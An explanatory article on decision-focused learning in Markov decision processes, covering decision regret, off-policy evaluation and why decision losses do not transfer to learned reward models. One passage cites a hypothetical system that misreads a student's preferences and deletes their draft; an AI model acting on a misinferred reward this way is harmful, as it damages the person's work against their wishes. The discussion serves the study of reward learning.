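# Why decision losses for learned environment models do not carry over directly to learned reward models

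## What is a decision loss, and why score a learned model by one?

A decision loss scores a machine-learning model by the decisions that follow from its predictions, whereas an ordinary training loss scores the predictions themselves. For example, a navigation service might predict travel times and use them to compute a route. The ordinary loss is the error in the predicted minutes, and the decision loss is the time a driver wastes by following the computed route when a faster one exists. The two losses can differ greatly, because a large error on a road that nobody would take doesn't change the route, while a small error can make the service choose the slower of two routes with similar travel times.

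Work on decision losses comes from operations research and machine learning, and most of it concerns models that predict facts about the world, such as traffic, demand for a product or the course of a disease. A planning system may also have to learn its reward function, which represents what a person wants from it. Whether a decision loss can be used to train that function too depends on what goes into the score of a decision.

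### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process is the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it in the usual way. At every step the environment is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function R assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. The model also includes a distribution over starting states.

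A road network is a simple example. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the state is the stretch of road the car is on, the action is the choice of the next stretch, and each stretch takes a certain amount of time and fuel.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the total discounted reward it collects on average, and solving the process means finding a policy with the highest return. Designers often lack either the transition function or the reward. A dynamics model estimates the transition function from data. There are two main ways to learn a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward from observed behaviour,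 assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward to people's comparisons of behaviours, usually assuming, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes it, that people tend to prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward.

One more quantity makes the structure of the problem visible. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each pair of state and action:

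η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state and repeats one action forever has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on that pair and zero everywhere else. Any other policy spreads the same total of 10 over more pairs. Now, every visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so the return is the sum over all pairs of visits times reward:

return = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

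This follows from writing the return as the expected sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), expanding each expectation into probabilities times rewards, and grouping the terms by state-action pair. For a fixed occupancy, the return is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the return, and a weighted mix of two reward functions gives the same mix of their returns.

The occupancy depends on the policy and the transitions, not on the reward. Karwowski and colleagues use this to describe planning geometrically. The achievable occupancies form a convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, each corner belongs to a policy that never randomizes, and the best policy is a corner that lies furthest in the direction of the reward. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, write the same problem as a linear program with the reward in the objective and the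 transition probabilities in the constraints. A wrong dynamics model therefore gives the planner the wrong set of achievable occupancies, whereas a wrong reward leaves the set unchanged but misranks the occupancies in it.

### Predict, then optimize

Planning with a learned model is one case of a wider pattern called predict-then-optimize. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) starts with the example of vehicle routing, where a model predicts the travel time on every edge of a road network from the hour, the weather and current traffic, and a solver then finds the best route for the predicted times. Engineers usually train the model by two-stage learning. They fit it for predictive accuracy, for instance with squared error, and bring in the optimizer only afterwards, so the fitting doesn't account for how the optimizer will use the predictions.

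Decision-focused learning puts the optimizer inside the training loop. For each training example, the model makes a prediction, the optimizer solves the predicted problem, a loss scores the solution, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to improve that score. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) extends this method to Markov decision processes with missing transition probabilities or rewards. A model predicts the missing values from features such as the terrain of a conservation park or the characteristics of a patient. A reinforcement learning algorithm then solves the predicted process, and off-policy evaluation (estimating a policy's return from data logged under a different policy) scores the resulting policy. The paper tests the method on finding poachers' snares and on tuberculosis treatment, both with unknown transitions, and on a grid world with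 unknown rewards. On problems held out from training, the decision-focused version scored better than the two-stage one. The logged data include a reward at every step, so even in the grid world the policy could be evaluated against recorded rewards.

The score at the centre of most of this work is decision regret:

decision regret = (true value of the best available decision) − (true value of the decision chosen with the prediction)

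Both terms use true values, and the prediction affects the loss only by determining which decision is chosen. Elmachtoub and Grigas, who minimize costs, subtract in the opposite order and call the result the SPO loss. When several decisions look equally good under the prediction, their definition uses the one that is truly worst. If it used the best one, a model could get a loss of zero by predicting zero for everything, since every decision would then look optimal.

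When the true values are on record, the best achievable value is a constant, so minimizing regret is equivalent to maximizing the true value of the chosen decision. Liu (2026) notes in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that this simplification holds only if the true values are fully observed.

In a Markov decision process, the decision is a policy, and its true value is the return it earns in the real environment under the true reward. Zhao and colleagues show that when the dynamics are learned, multiplying the true reward by the occupancy computed under the predicted dynamics can give a higher return than any policy could earn in the real environment, so a model could improve its score by predicting the dynamics incorrectly.

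### Three plans

A small example shows that regret need not fall as accuracy rises. A system must choose one of three plans, and only speed and safety matter. Plan A scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, plan B scores 0 on speed and 1 on safety, and plan C scores 0.6 on both. A person gives speed a weight of p and safety a weight of 1 − p, and a plan's value is the weighted sum of its scores. So A is worth p, B is worth 1 − p, and C is worth 0.6 for any p. One can read the plans as three policies and each score as a return under a reward for speed alone or for safety alone. Because return is linear in reward, the weighted sum is then the return under the person's own reward.

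Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate their method with a choice of the same form. A city route scores −1.8 on time and −2.0 on fuel, and a highway route scores −2.1 on time and −1.2 on fuel. For a driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway route −5.4, so the driver should take the highway even though it is slower.

Let the true p be 0.3. The plans are then worth 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and B is best. A system that has only an estimate of p will choose as follows:

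| Estimate of p | Plan that looks best | True value of that plan | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | B | 0.7 | 0 |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | C | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| above 0.6 | A | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 are both off by 0.2, so each has a squared error of 0.04 and two-stage learning rates them equally. But the estimate of 0.1 leads to plan B and no regret, while the estimate of 0.5 leads to plan C and a regret of 0.1. An estimate of 0 would mean that the person doesn't care about speed at all. Its squared error is more than twice that of the 0.5 estimate, but it still leads to the right choice.

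*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, makes the same point with a knapsack that holds one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 gives the same squared error as predicting 2.5 and 2, but only the second prediction selects the wrong item, with a regret of 0.5. Predicting 1.5 and 4 gives a larger squared error than either but has zero regret.

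### When the decision loss is worth having

None of this would matter if the model's predictions were perfect, because regret would then be zero. Small errors give little regret. In the three-plan case, B's advantage over C is 0.4 − p, so it changes by as much as p does. If an estimate of p makes C look at least as good as B, B's true advantage is no larger than the error in that estimate. With an error of 0.2, the regret is at most 0.2, and here it is 0.1. For linear problems in general, Liu bounds regret by the prediction error times the diameter of the set of available decisions.

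When the unknown numbers enter the objective linearly, the best decision depends only on their average given the features, which is what least squares estimates. With a flexible enough model and plenty of data, two-stage learning would therefore arrive at the best decisions without using the optimizer in training.

When a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, it must be wrong somewhere, and the loss used to fit it determines where. Elmachtoub and Grigas show this with a choice between two roads. Each road's cost is a curved function of a single feature, but the model, fitted to twenty observations, can use only straight lines. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the higher-cost road over a range of the feature. The lines fitted by decision loss look nothing like the data, but they cross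 in the right place and give the correct choice on all twenty observations. In larger shortest-path experiments, the benefit of decision loss generally grew with the degree of misspecification.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that training on decision error improves the two largest terms of the regret when the model is misspecified, but that the traditional approach can do better when the model is nearly right. Liu's explanation is that turning predictions into decisions discards information. In the three-plan example, the decision loss treats 0.1 and 0.39 as equally good estimates of 0.3. Ignoring that difference helps when the model cannot be accurate everywhere, but it wastes data if the model could be.

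### A loss with no slope

The same loss of information makes decision regret hard to train on. In the table, regret is 0 when the estimate of p is below 0.4, 0.1 when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.4 when it is above 0.6. Most machine-learning models are trained by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. At an estimate of 0.5, the derivative of the regret is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the estimate. Moving it to 0.45 would bring the system closer to the right decision, but the regret would still be 0.1.

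Every linear problem with finitely many corner solutions behaves this way. Liu describes the space of possible predictions as divided into cones, one for each corner. The decision is the same everywhere inside a cone, so regret is constant there and can jump only at a boundary. Multiplying a prediction by a positive constant keeps it in the same cone, so regret does not depend on the prediction's scale. Zhao and colleagues observe the same flatness in the true regret for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, because the policy changes only when a different one becomes optimal. Averaging over many training examples adds more jumps, but the loss is still flat between them. A better search method may not help either, because Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that yes-or-no classification, scored by counting mistakes, is a special case of their loss, and minimizing that count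 exactly can be computationally intractable.

Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, which has a usable gradient and tends to fall when regret falls. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes SPO+, a convex upper bound on regret that Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced, as one of the first and most widely used surrogates. SPO+ avoids the flatness of regret, but computing it still requires the true cost vector of every training example.

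## Where does the ground truth come from when the environment is what is learned?

When a model predicts travel times, the true times come from records of past traffic. With complete records, one can calculate how long every possible route would have taken on a given day, including routes that nobody drove. Policies are harder to score because usually nobody has tried them in the real environment. A conservation agency cannot test thousands of patrol policies in a real park to find out which predictions lead to good ones. It does have logs of past patrols, and Wang and colleagues take their ground truth from such logs.

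### From features to a score

The method starts from a set of training processes. Each has features x and trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards recorded under a policy called the behaviour policy. A new process, such as a park that no ranger has patrolled yet, has features but no trajectories. For each training process, a predictive model m with weights w computes the missing parameters, θ = m(x), and a reinforcement learning algorithm returns a policy π for them. Off-policy evaluation then uses the trajectories to score π, and gradient ascent changes w to raise the score.

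Prediction and planning use no ground truth, so they produce a policy whether θ is right or wrong. Only the evaluation uses the recorded data.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The logs show what happened under the behaviour policy, and the new policy would often have acted differently. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories whose actions the new policy would be likely to choose. For trajectory i up to step t, the weight is a product of ratios:

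ρᵢₜ = Π π(a | s) / π_beh(a | s), over all steps up to t

A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. The evaluation therefore needs no dynamics model, and a predictive model cannot raise its score by predicting transitions that don't occur in the real environment.

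The estimated return is then

Σₜ γᵗ · (Σᵢ ρᵢₜ rᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ ρᵢₜ)

where rᵢₜ is the reward recorded at step t of trajectory i. The fraction is a weighted average of the recorded rewards at that step, and the outer sum discounts these averages and adds them up.

Suppose the behaviour policy turned left or right with equal probability, and the new policy turns left 90% of the time. A recorded left turn gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a recorded right turn gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If left turns earned 1, right turns earned 0, and the log has equal numbers of each, the weighted average is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9, which is what the new policy would earn.

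The correction becomes less reliable with every step, because the ratios multiply and a few trajectories end up with most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σᵢ ρᵢₜ)² / Σᵢ ρᵢₜ². In the example, the effective sample size of 100 trajectories is about 61 after one step and about 8 after five. Wang and colleagues add up the effective sample sizes of all steps and subtract a penalty that grows as the total shrinks. This penalty steers the model away from policies for which the logs contain little evidence.

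### The gradient back to the predictor

To adjust w, the method needs to know how a small change in the weights alters the score. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

d(score)/dw = d(score)/dπ · dπ/dθ · dθ/dw

The first factor follows from the estimator, since π appears in the weights ρ. The last factor is the ordinary derivative of a neural network. The middle factor is the change in the best policy when the predicted parameters change, and the planner has no formula for it.

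Wang and colleagues get it from the condition that makes a policy optimal. Let J(π, θ) be the return of π in the predicted process. At the best policy, the gradient of J with respect to π is zero. If θ changes a little, π has to change so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

dπ/dθ = −(∇²_ππ J)⁻¹ · ∇²_θπ J

The inverted matrix describes how J curves around the best policy, and the other matrix describes how a change in θ changes the slope of J there. The method also works when J is the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent the estimated values of successive states are with each other.

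The formula assumes that the policy changes smoothly with θ, but an exact planner switches abruptly between policies. During training, the planner therefore replaces each maximum over actions with a softmax, a weighted average that favours the better actions. A small change in θ then shifts the action probabilities slightly, so the score has a slope.

A neural network policy has so many parameters that computing the full curvature matrix would have pushed training past a day, so the experiments use two approximations. The one that takes less computation replaces the matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, which discards the curvature. The other keeps a low-rank estimate from sampled trajectories, in a form that is easy to invert. According to *DT^2* (2026), the need to differentiate through the optimizer limits how complex the models and policies in this line of work can be. The paper's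 method avoids this problem by training a model to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly.

The training procedure also keeps a small share of the ordinary prediction loss, which usually helped in tests on the snare problem. Too much made the method behave more like two-stage learning. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) address the same difficulty in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*. They find that training on the decision loss alone often converges unstably, because the loss is flat in some places and very steep in others, so they use the gradient of the prediction loss to guide the early updates.

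### Three test problems

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. In the gridworld, an agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and has 20 steps. The opposite corner has a reward of about 5, a fifth of the cells in between are cliffs with a reward of about −10, and the rest have a reward of about 0. The agent knows how its moves work but not the cells' rewards. In the snare problem, a ranger visits one of 20 sites at each step and gets a reward of 1 for removing a snare and −1 otherwise. The missing parameters are the probabilities that a poacher sets a snare at each site. In the tuberculosis problem, a health worker visits one of five patients on each of 30 days, and the reward is the number of patients taking their medication. The model has to predict how each patient's adherence changes with and without a visit.

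Each experiment used seven processes for training, one for validation and two for testing, with 100 trajectories per process. The logs came either from random actions or from a near-optimal policy. The table gives the average estimated return on the test processes over 30 runs, where higher is better. "Return" and "Bellman" stand for the two choices of J.

| Problem and logs | Two-stage | Return, identity | Bellman, identity | Return, low-rank | Bellman, low-rank |
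|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, random | −12.0 | −11.7 | −9.6 | −11.2 | −11.3 |
| Gridworld, near-optimal | 4.2 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Snares, near-optimal | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| Tuberculosis, near-optimal | 38.7 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 41.1 |

The low-rank versions beat two-stage learning in all six rows, but on the gridworld with random logs the gain is less than one point and the standard errors are above one. The clearest gain is on snares with near-optimal logs, where they score 4.8 against 3.7, with standard errors of 0.3. The identity versions do worse than two-stage learning on snares with both kinds of log, and one of them scores below zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the crude approximation of the curvature, which makes the gradient noisy.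 So a correct decision loss does not guarantee better decisions if the gradient is poor. The test scores are themselves off-policy estimates, so they are only as accurate as the estimator.

### Missing rewards that somebody recorded

In the gridworld, the method trained a reward model, so this example is the most relevant to whether a decision loss can train a reward. The training worked because the logs include a reward at every step. Two-stage learning also relied on these recorded rewards, fitting its predictions to them by squared error.

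Predict-then-optimize began with problems in which only the objective is predicted. In route planning, for example, the travel times are the coefficients of the objective, and the road network, which determines the available routes, is known. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual smoothing methods assume predictions change only the objective. Learning transitions is harder because a wrong prediction also changes which occupancies look achievable. Decision losses can therefore work for learned objectives as well as learned dynamics, but in both cases they need a recorded outcome to score decisions against.

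An objective can contain both observed and unobserved parts. For the driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, a clock can measure the minutes and a fuel gauge the litres, but no instrument measures the weights. Once somebody has fixed the weights, a decision loss can train models of both time and fuel use. Similarly, trying plans A, B and C could reveal each plan's speed and safety, but not p, the weight that the person gives to speed. Without p, we cannot calculate the regret from choosing plan C.

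In practice, designers often avoid this problem by choosing a reward they can record. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SAHELI, which the Indian non-profit ARMMAN used to support pregnant women and new mothers. ARMMAN sends them automated voice messages with health advice, but many stop listening after a while. Health workers can phone only a few of the women each week, so SAHELI selects whom to call. Its model predicts how each woman's listening will change with and without a call. The training method is the one Wang and colleagues used, with off-policy evaluation on past listening logs as the score. The reward is 1 for every week in which a woman listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

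A randomized trial compared the two ways of training the model. It split 9,000 participants into three equal groups, two of which each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 cumulative engagement drops, a measure that adds up the weekly declines from initial listening. Calls scheduled by the two-stage model reduced this by 10%, and those scheduled by the decision-focused model reduced it by 31%. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because the outcome came from real participants rather than an estimator.

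The trial measured listening, but ARMMAN's purpose is to improve health. A model trained on listening logs has low regret with respect to listening, which leaves open whether it also improves health. Verma and colleagues investigated this in a second study with 34,453 participants, using telephone interviews about whether mothers took iron, folic acid and calcium supplements. They report statistically significant improvements in health behaviours. The training loss could not have shown this, because the listening logs have no data on supplements.

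### Training on the complete true process

For every training example, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires the true reward function and the true transition probabilities of the whole process, which is much more than a log provides. At deployment, the model has to work from features alone.

The method needs both to stop a model from raising its score by predicting the dynamics incorrectly. Let y be the occupancy that the planner computes under the predicted dynamics. For each state, the method compares the visits that y contains with the visits that the true transitions would produce from y. Call the difference v(s). The loss is

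−Σ r(s, a) · y(s, a) + Σ V(s) · v(s) + k · Σ v(s)²

where r is the true reward, V(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s in the true process, and k is a positive constant. If the predicted dynamics put the agent in a valuable state more often than the real ones would, the second term charges the full value of that state for every extra visit. The third term adds a penalty that grows with the size of the mismatch.

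Let Q(s, a) be the true return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Rearranging the sums shows that the loss exceeds its value at the true optimum by

Σ y(s, a) · [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + k · Σ v(s)²

The bracket is the amount lost by choosing a instead of the best action, so neither it nor the penalty is ever negative. The excess is zero exactly when y is optimal in the true process. Predicting the true parameters therefore minimizes the loss. But r, V and v all come from the true process, so this guarantee requires having that process for every training example.

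In a simulation, the ground truth is already known because the researchers generated the processes themselves. In one test, an inventory problem, the seller knows the price and the ordering cost and has to predict average demand. With 101 stock levels, the best version of the method had a mean regret of 39.2, against 53.8 for two-stage learning, with standard errors of 5.2 and 7.7. An earlier approach that penalizes only the mismatch in visits had a mean regret of 62.9, worse than two-stage learning.

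Another test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, requires recorded rewards but not the true transition probabilities. The learner has only a log of transitions and rewards, and it uses averages over that log in place of the true probabilities. Mean regret was about 3 for the best version and about 45 for two-stage learning, although Zhao and colleagues note that the linear program they solved was a heuristic approximation of the one they had derived.

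### When the log shows only the chosen action's outcome

Even in route planning, complete records are rare. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) considers data that include only the total travel time of each trip, not how long each road took or how long another route would have taken.

Since a route's time is the sum of its roads' times, one can still infer some of what is missing. Suppose every trip uses road a or b and then road c or d. Trips over a and c average 30 minutes, trips over a and d average 40, and trips over b and c average 35. Nobody has driven b and d, but that route must average 35 + 40 − 30 = 45 minutes. The totals do not determine the time on any single road, but the planner can choose a route without it. If the log covered only two routes, a with c and b with d, one could infer the sum of the other two routes' times but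 not which of them is faster.

Hu and colleagues state the two conditions this inference depends on, coverage and ignorability. Coverage means that past decisions varied enough to determine the cost of every available decision, as in the first version of the example. Ignorability means that past decisions did not depend on hidden factors related to the cost. If drivers avoided a road whenever the radio reported an accident there, and the log doesn't include the reports, the recorded trips will make that road look faster than it is.

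Under these conditions, one can estimate a full cost vector for each trip:

f(x) + Σ(x)⁺ z (c − z · f(x))

Here z marks the roads on the trip, c is the recorded total, and f(x) is a model of road times fitted to the totals by least squares. The matrix Σ(x) describes which combinations of roads past trips used under conditions x, and its pseudo-inverse Σ(x)⁺ corrects for uneven use. The direct method uses f(x) alone. Setting f to zero leaves only the reweighted totals. The full, doubly robust formula starts from the fitted times and corrects them with the reweighted errors. Hu and colleagues show that the estimated vectors can replace observed ones in surrogates such as SPO+.

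The score now depends on a second fitted model, f, whose errors add to the regret. Hu and colleagues suggest making f more flexible than the model that chooses the routes, so that the evaluation stays accurate even if the decision model is simple. Because f has to reproduce recorded totals, it stays tied to the truth.

For many decisions, there is no known formula that links the outcomes of different actions. A website that shows a visitor one news article learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but cannot calculate from that whether they would have clicked on another. Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, handle choices between two actions by pairing each record with the most similar one in which the other action was taken. The loss for a pair is the difference between the two recorded rewards, multiplied by a factor that is close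 to 1 if the model prefers the worse action and close to 0 if it prefers the better one. Their proof that regret approaches the lowest the model class allows requires both actions' outcomes for the same context. Real logs seldom contain both, and the experiments do not require them. On Yahoo news data from 2009, with articles shown at random, off-policy evaluation estimated click rates of 4.11 to 4.45% for their loss and 3.72 to 4.04% for squared error.

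A system can also learn while in use, and then its own decisions determine what it observes. In *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the system draws a cost prediction at random from a learned distribution, carries out the decision that is best under that prediction, and records the cost. Training then makes predictions that led to low costs more likely. This gives a gradient that is correct on average, using only the observed cost of each decision and without differentiating through the optimizer. Because this gradient is noisy, the method combines it with a second gradient from a cost model fitted to the same observations. The convergence proof assumes that this model can represent the true average costs and that the system tries sufficiently varied decisions.

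In the experiments, cumulative regret was lower when the system observed the cost of each selected component, such as each road on the route, than when it observed only the total. The reduction was 26 to 58% on the three synthetic problems and about 39% on an energy-scheduling problem with real prices. With totals only, the method had a lower mean regret than the three contextual-bandit baselines on all four problems, though two standard algorithms for linear costs did slightly better on shortest paths.

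All of this work reduces how much a log has to contain, but the system must still be able to recover the realized cost of the decision it carried out, which Benslimane and colleagues make their first assumption. For a trip, that cost may just be the number of minutes it took. If the cost also depends on how the driver weighs minutes against fuel, a log of minutes and litres does not contain it. Nor can it be recovered by using a learned weight to score decisions that were chosen with that same weight.

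## Why does the same loss fail when the reward is what is learned?

A decision loss for a learned reward is easy to write down. A planner finds the best policy under the learned reward R̂, and the loss is the return that this policy gives up under the true reward R. Let R · η be the return of a policy with occupancy η, and let η̂ be the occupancy of the policy that is best under R̂. Then

loss(R̂) = max_η R · η − R · η̂

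where the maximum runs over all achievable occupancies. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy in the same form. The true reward determines which policy is best, how much that policy is worth, and how much the chosen policy is worth.

Zhao and colleagues train a dynamics model on data that includes the true reward, R. If the reward itself has to be learned, R is missing from all three places.

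### A reward that scores itself

The obvious substitute for R is the best available estimate of it, which is R̂. The loss then becomes

max_η R̂ · η − R̂ · η̂

By definition, η̂ is the occupancy with the highest return under R̂, so the two terms are equal and the loss is zero. This holds for any R̂, including the true reward, its negative, and a constant reward under which all policies are equally good. The gradient is also zero, so training would leave any initial guess unchanged. The SPO loss breaks ties in favour of the truly worst decision, but doing the same doesn't help because finding that decision requires the true reward.

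In the example with three plans, the person's true weight on speed is p = 0.3. The table compares the loss the system would calculate from its own estimate with the person's actual loss.

| Estimate of p | Plan chosen | Value of the plan under the estimate | Regret under the estimate | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
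| 0.7 | A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With an estimate of 0.7, plan A scores 0.7, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3. The system therefore chooses A and calculates a regret of 0, but the person loses 0.4.

Maximizing the value of the chosen plan instead of minimizing regret makes the problem worse. The best achievable value is constant when the true values are on record, but here it changes with the estimate. It is highest when the estimate is 0 or 1, because a single plan then satisfies the imagined person completely, so training would push the estimate to one of these extremes. If the rewards are unbounded, training could also keep raising the value forever by adding a constant to every reward.

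The same loss would also fail for a dynamics model if its decisions were scored with the model's own predictions. If a navigation service judged its routes by its own predicted travel times, the route it picked would always appear to be the fastest. But the service can use the driver's actual travel time instead.

### What outcomes can show

The decision loss is still well defined for a learned reward. If a reward function R describes what a person wants, then each candidate R̂ has a definite loss, even if no one can calculate it. Researchers calculate such losses in simulations, where they wrote R themselves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, hide the true reward while their algorithms learn from preferences, then use it to evaluate the resulting policies. With a real person, researchers don't have R, so they can't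 calculate the loss this way.

Records of outcomes don't supply the true reward either. Suppose a log contains states and actions but no rewards. The probability of a logged trajectory, given its starting state, is the product of the behaviour policy's action probabilities, π_beh(a | s), and the transition probabilities. A wrong dynamics model makes the log less probable, so enough varied data will reveal the error. The reward does not appear in this product, so if the logged actions were random, every reward function makes the log equally probable, and more data won't help distinguish between them. Off-policy evaluation can still use the log to estimate how often a new policy would visit each state, but it needs a recorded reward for each step to estimate the policy's return.

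Regan and Boutilier call the assumption that reward is observable a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature, except in settings with simple performance criteria that can be objectively defined and observed. ARMMAN's listening criterion and the recorded rewards in Wang and colleagues' gridworld both fall under this exception.

Regan and Boutilier also point out that dynamics tend to be stable within an application, whereas rewards vary from user to user. One set of traffic records can be used for every driver, but one driver's weight on fuel is a poor guide to another's. Asking people directly for their reward function is also hard, because it requires a number for every state and action, and people struggle to put precise numbers on how much they want something. When asked for a state's immediate reward, they may also rate it highly because it leads to good states later.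 For these reasons, Regan and Boutilier ask simpler questions and choose policies by minimax regret, which limits the loss under the worst reward still considered possible.

### Is a reward just another hidden parameter?

A statistician might ask why the reward can't be treated as another hidden parameter and inferred from its effects. For example, nobody observes the probability that a poacher sets a snare at a given site, but rangers can estimate it from the snares they find.

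A reward can also be inferred from its effects, but these differ in kind from the effects of a transition probability. A site with a snare probability of 0.3 will have snares on about 30% of days, whereas the definition of a reward doesn't specify what one will observe if the reward is high. Evidence about a reward comes from people's choices and judgments. If a person produced the log, π_beh depends on that person's reward, so the logged actions carry information about it. Extracting that information requires a model of how people get from a reward to a choice.

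The usual way to learn from preferences makes the need explicit. For each pair of behaviours that a person has compared, the loss is

−log P(the person prefers the one they preferred | R̂)

Knox and colleagues note that this loss is under-specified until someone defines P. Most work defines P as a logistic function of the difference in total reward.

Suppose a person picks plan A over plan C. If people always choose correctly, p must be at least 0.6. If they choose with logistic noise, a person with p = 0.3 would pick A about 43% of the time and a person with p = 0.9 about 57%, so one answer hardly changes the estimate of p. The person may also have a false belief about the plans. Someone who thinks A scores 0.5 on safety, when it scores 0, would value it at p + 0.5(1 − p) and prefer it to C whenever p is above 0.2. That person's true p could be 0.3, but a system that assumed correct choices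 would infer at least 0.6, choose plan A, and cause a regret of 0.4.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A system that instead assumed the student strongly prefers immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and might then delete the draft so the student can write it again.

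Demonstrations, answers to questions and judgements of finished behaviour can each stand in for the true reward only if we assume something about how people produce them.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system cannot learn both this model and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

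Even in the easiest case, where the system already knows the policy π completely, every reward function is compatible with π. For any reward R, a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives will produce π from R. More observation therefore cannot identify the reward. It does help with a more familiar ambiguity, in which several rewards make the same behaviour optimal in one environment but not in others.

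The result implies that for any policy a system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. It follows from the linearity of return. Replacing R with −R turns the worst policy into the best one, so a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of the gap. In the three-plan example, choosing C has a regret of 0.1 under the true weights and 0.3 under their negatives, which add up to the gap between 0.7 and 0.3.

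When several explanations fit the data, scientists normally prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they find that absurd pairs are among the simplest. For example, a driver who chooses the highway might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want only to take the actions they in fact take, or want to avoid those actions and always choose what they want least. Each of these explanations can be written as a program for the driver's policy plus a few instructions. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair also produces the policy, so no compatible pair can have a much shorter program.

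These accounts of what the driver wants would be useless for scoring decisions. If the driver wants nothing, every route has zero regret, and if the driver wants to do exactly what they do, no other route can be better than the one they take.

Choosing the simplest account also does not reliably rule out the opposite of a sensible one. If (p, R) reproduces the driver's behaviour, so does an account in which the driver wants the opposite of R and plans to get the opposite of what they want. This second account is only slightly longer, since it adds two minus signs.

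Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible accounts are much more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to specify people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture and the weaker part of their argument. Human behaviour is very complex, and if people do act on wants and biases of roughly the kind we attribute to them, describing those might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. A problem would remain even then, because the choice between a reward and its exact opposite would depend on a few extra symbols, whose number varies with the programming language.

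Armstrong and Mindermann describe what is missing as a set of normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compare the result to Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share such assumptions.

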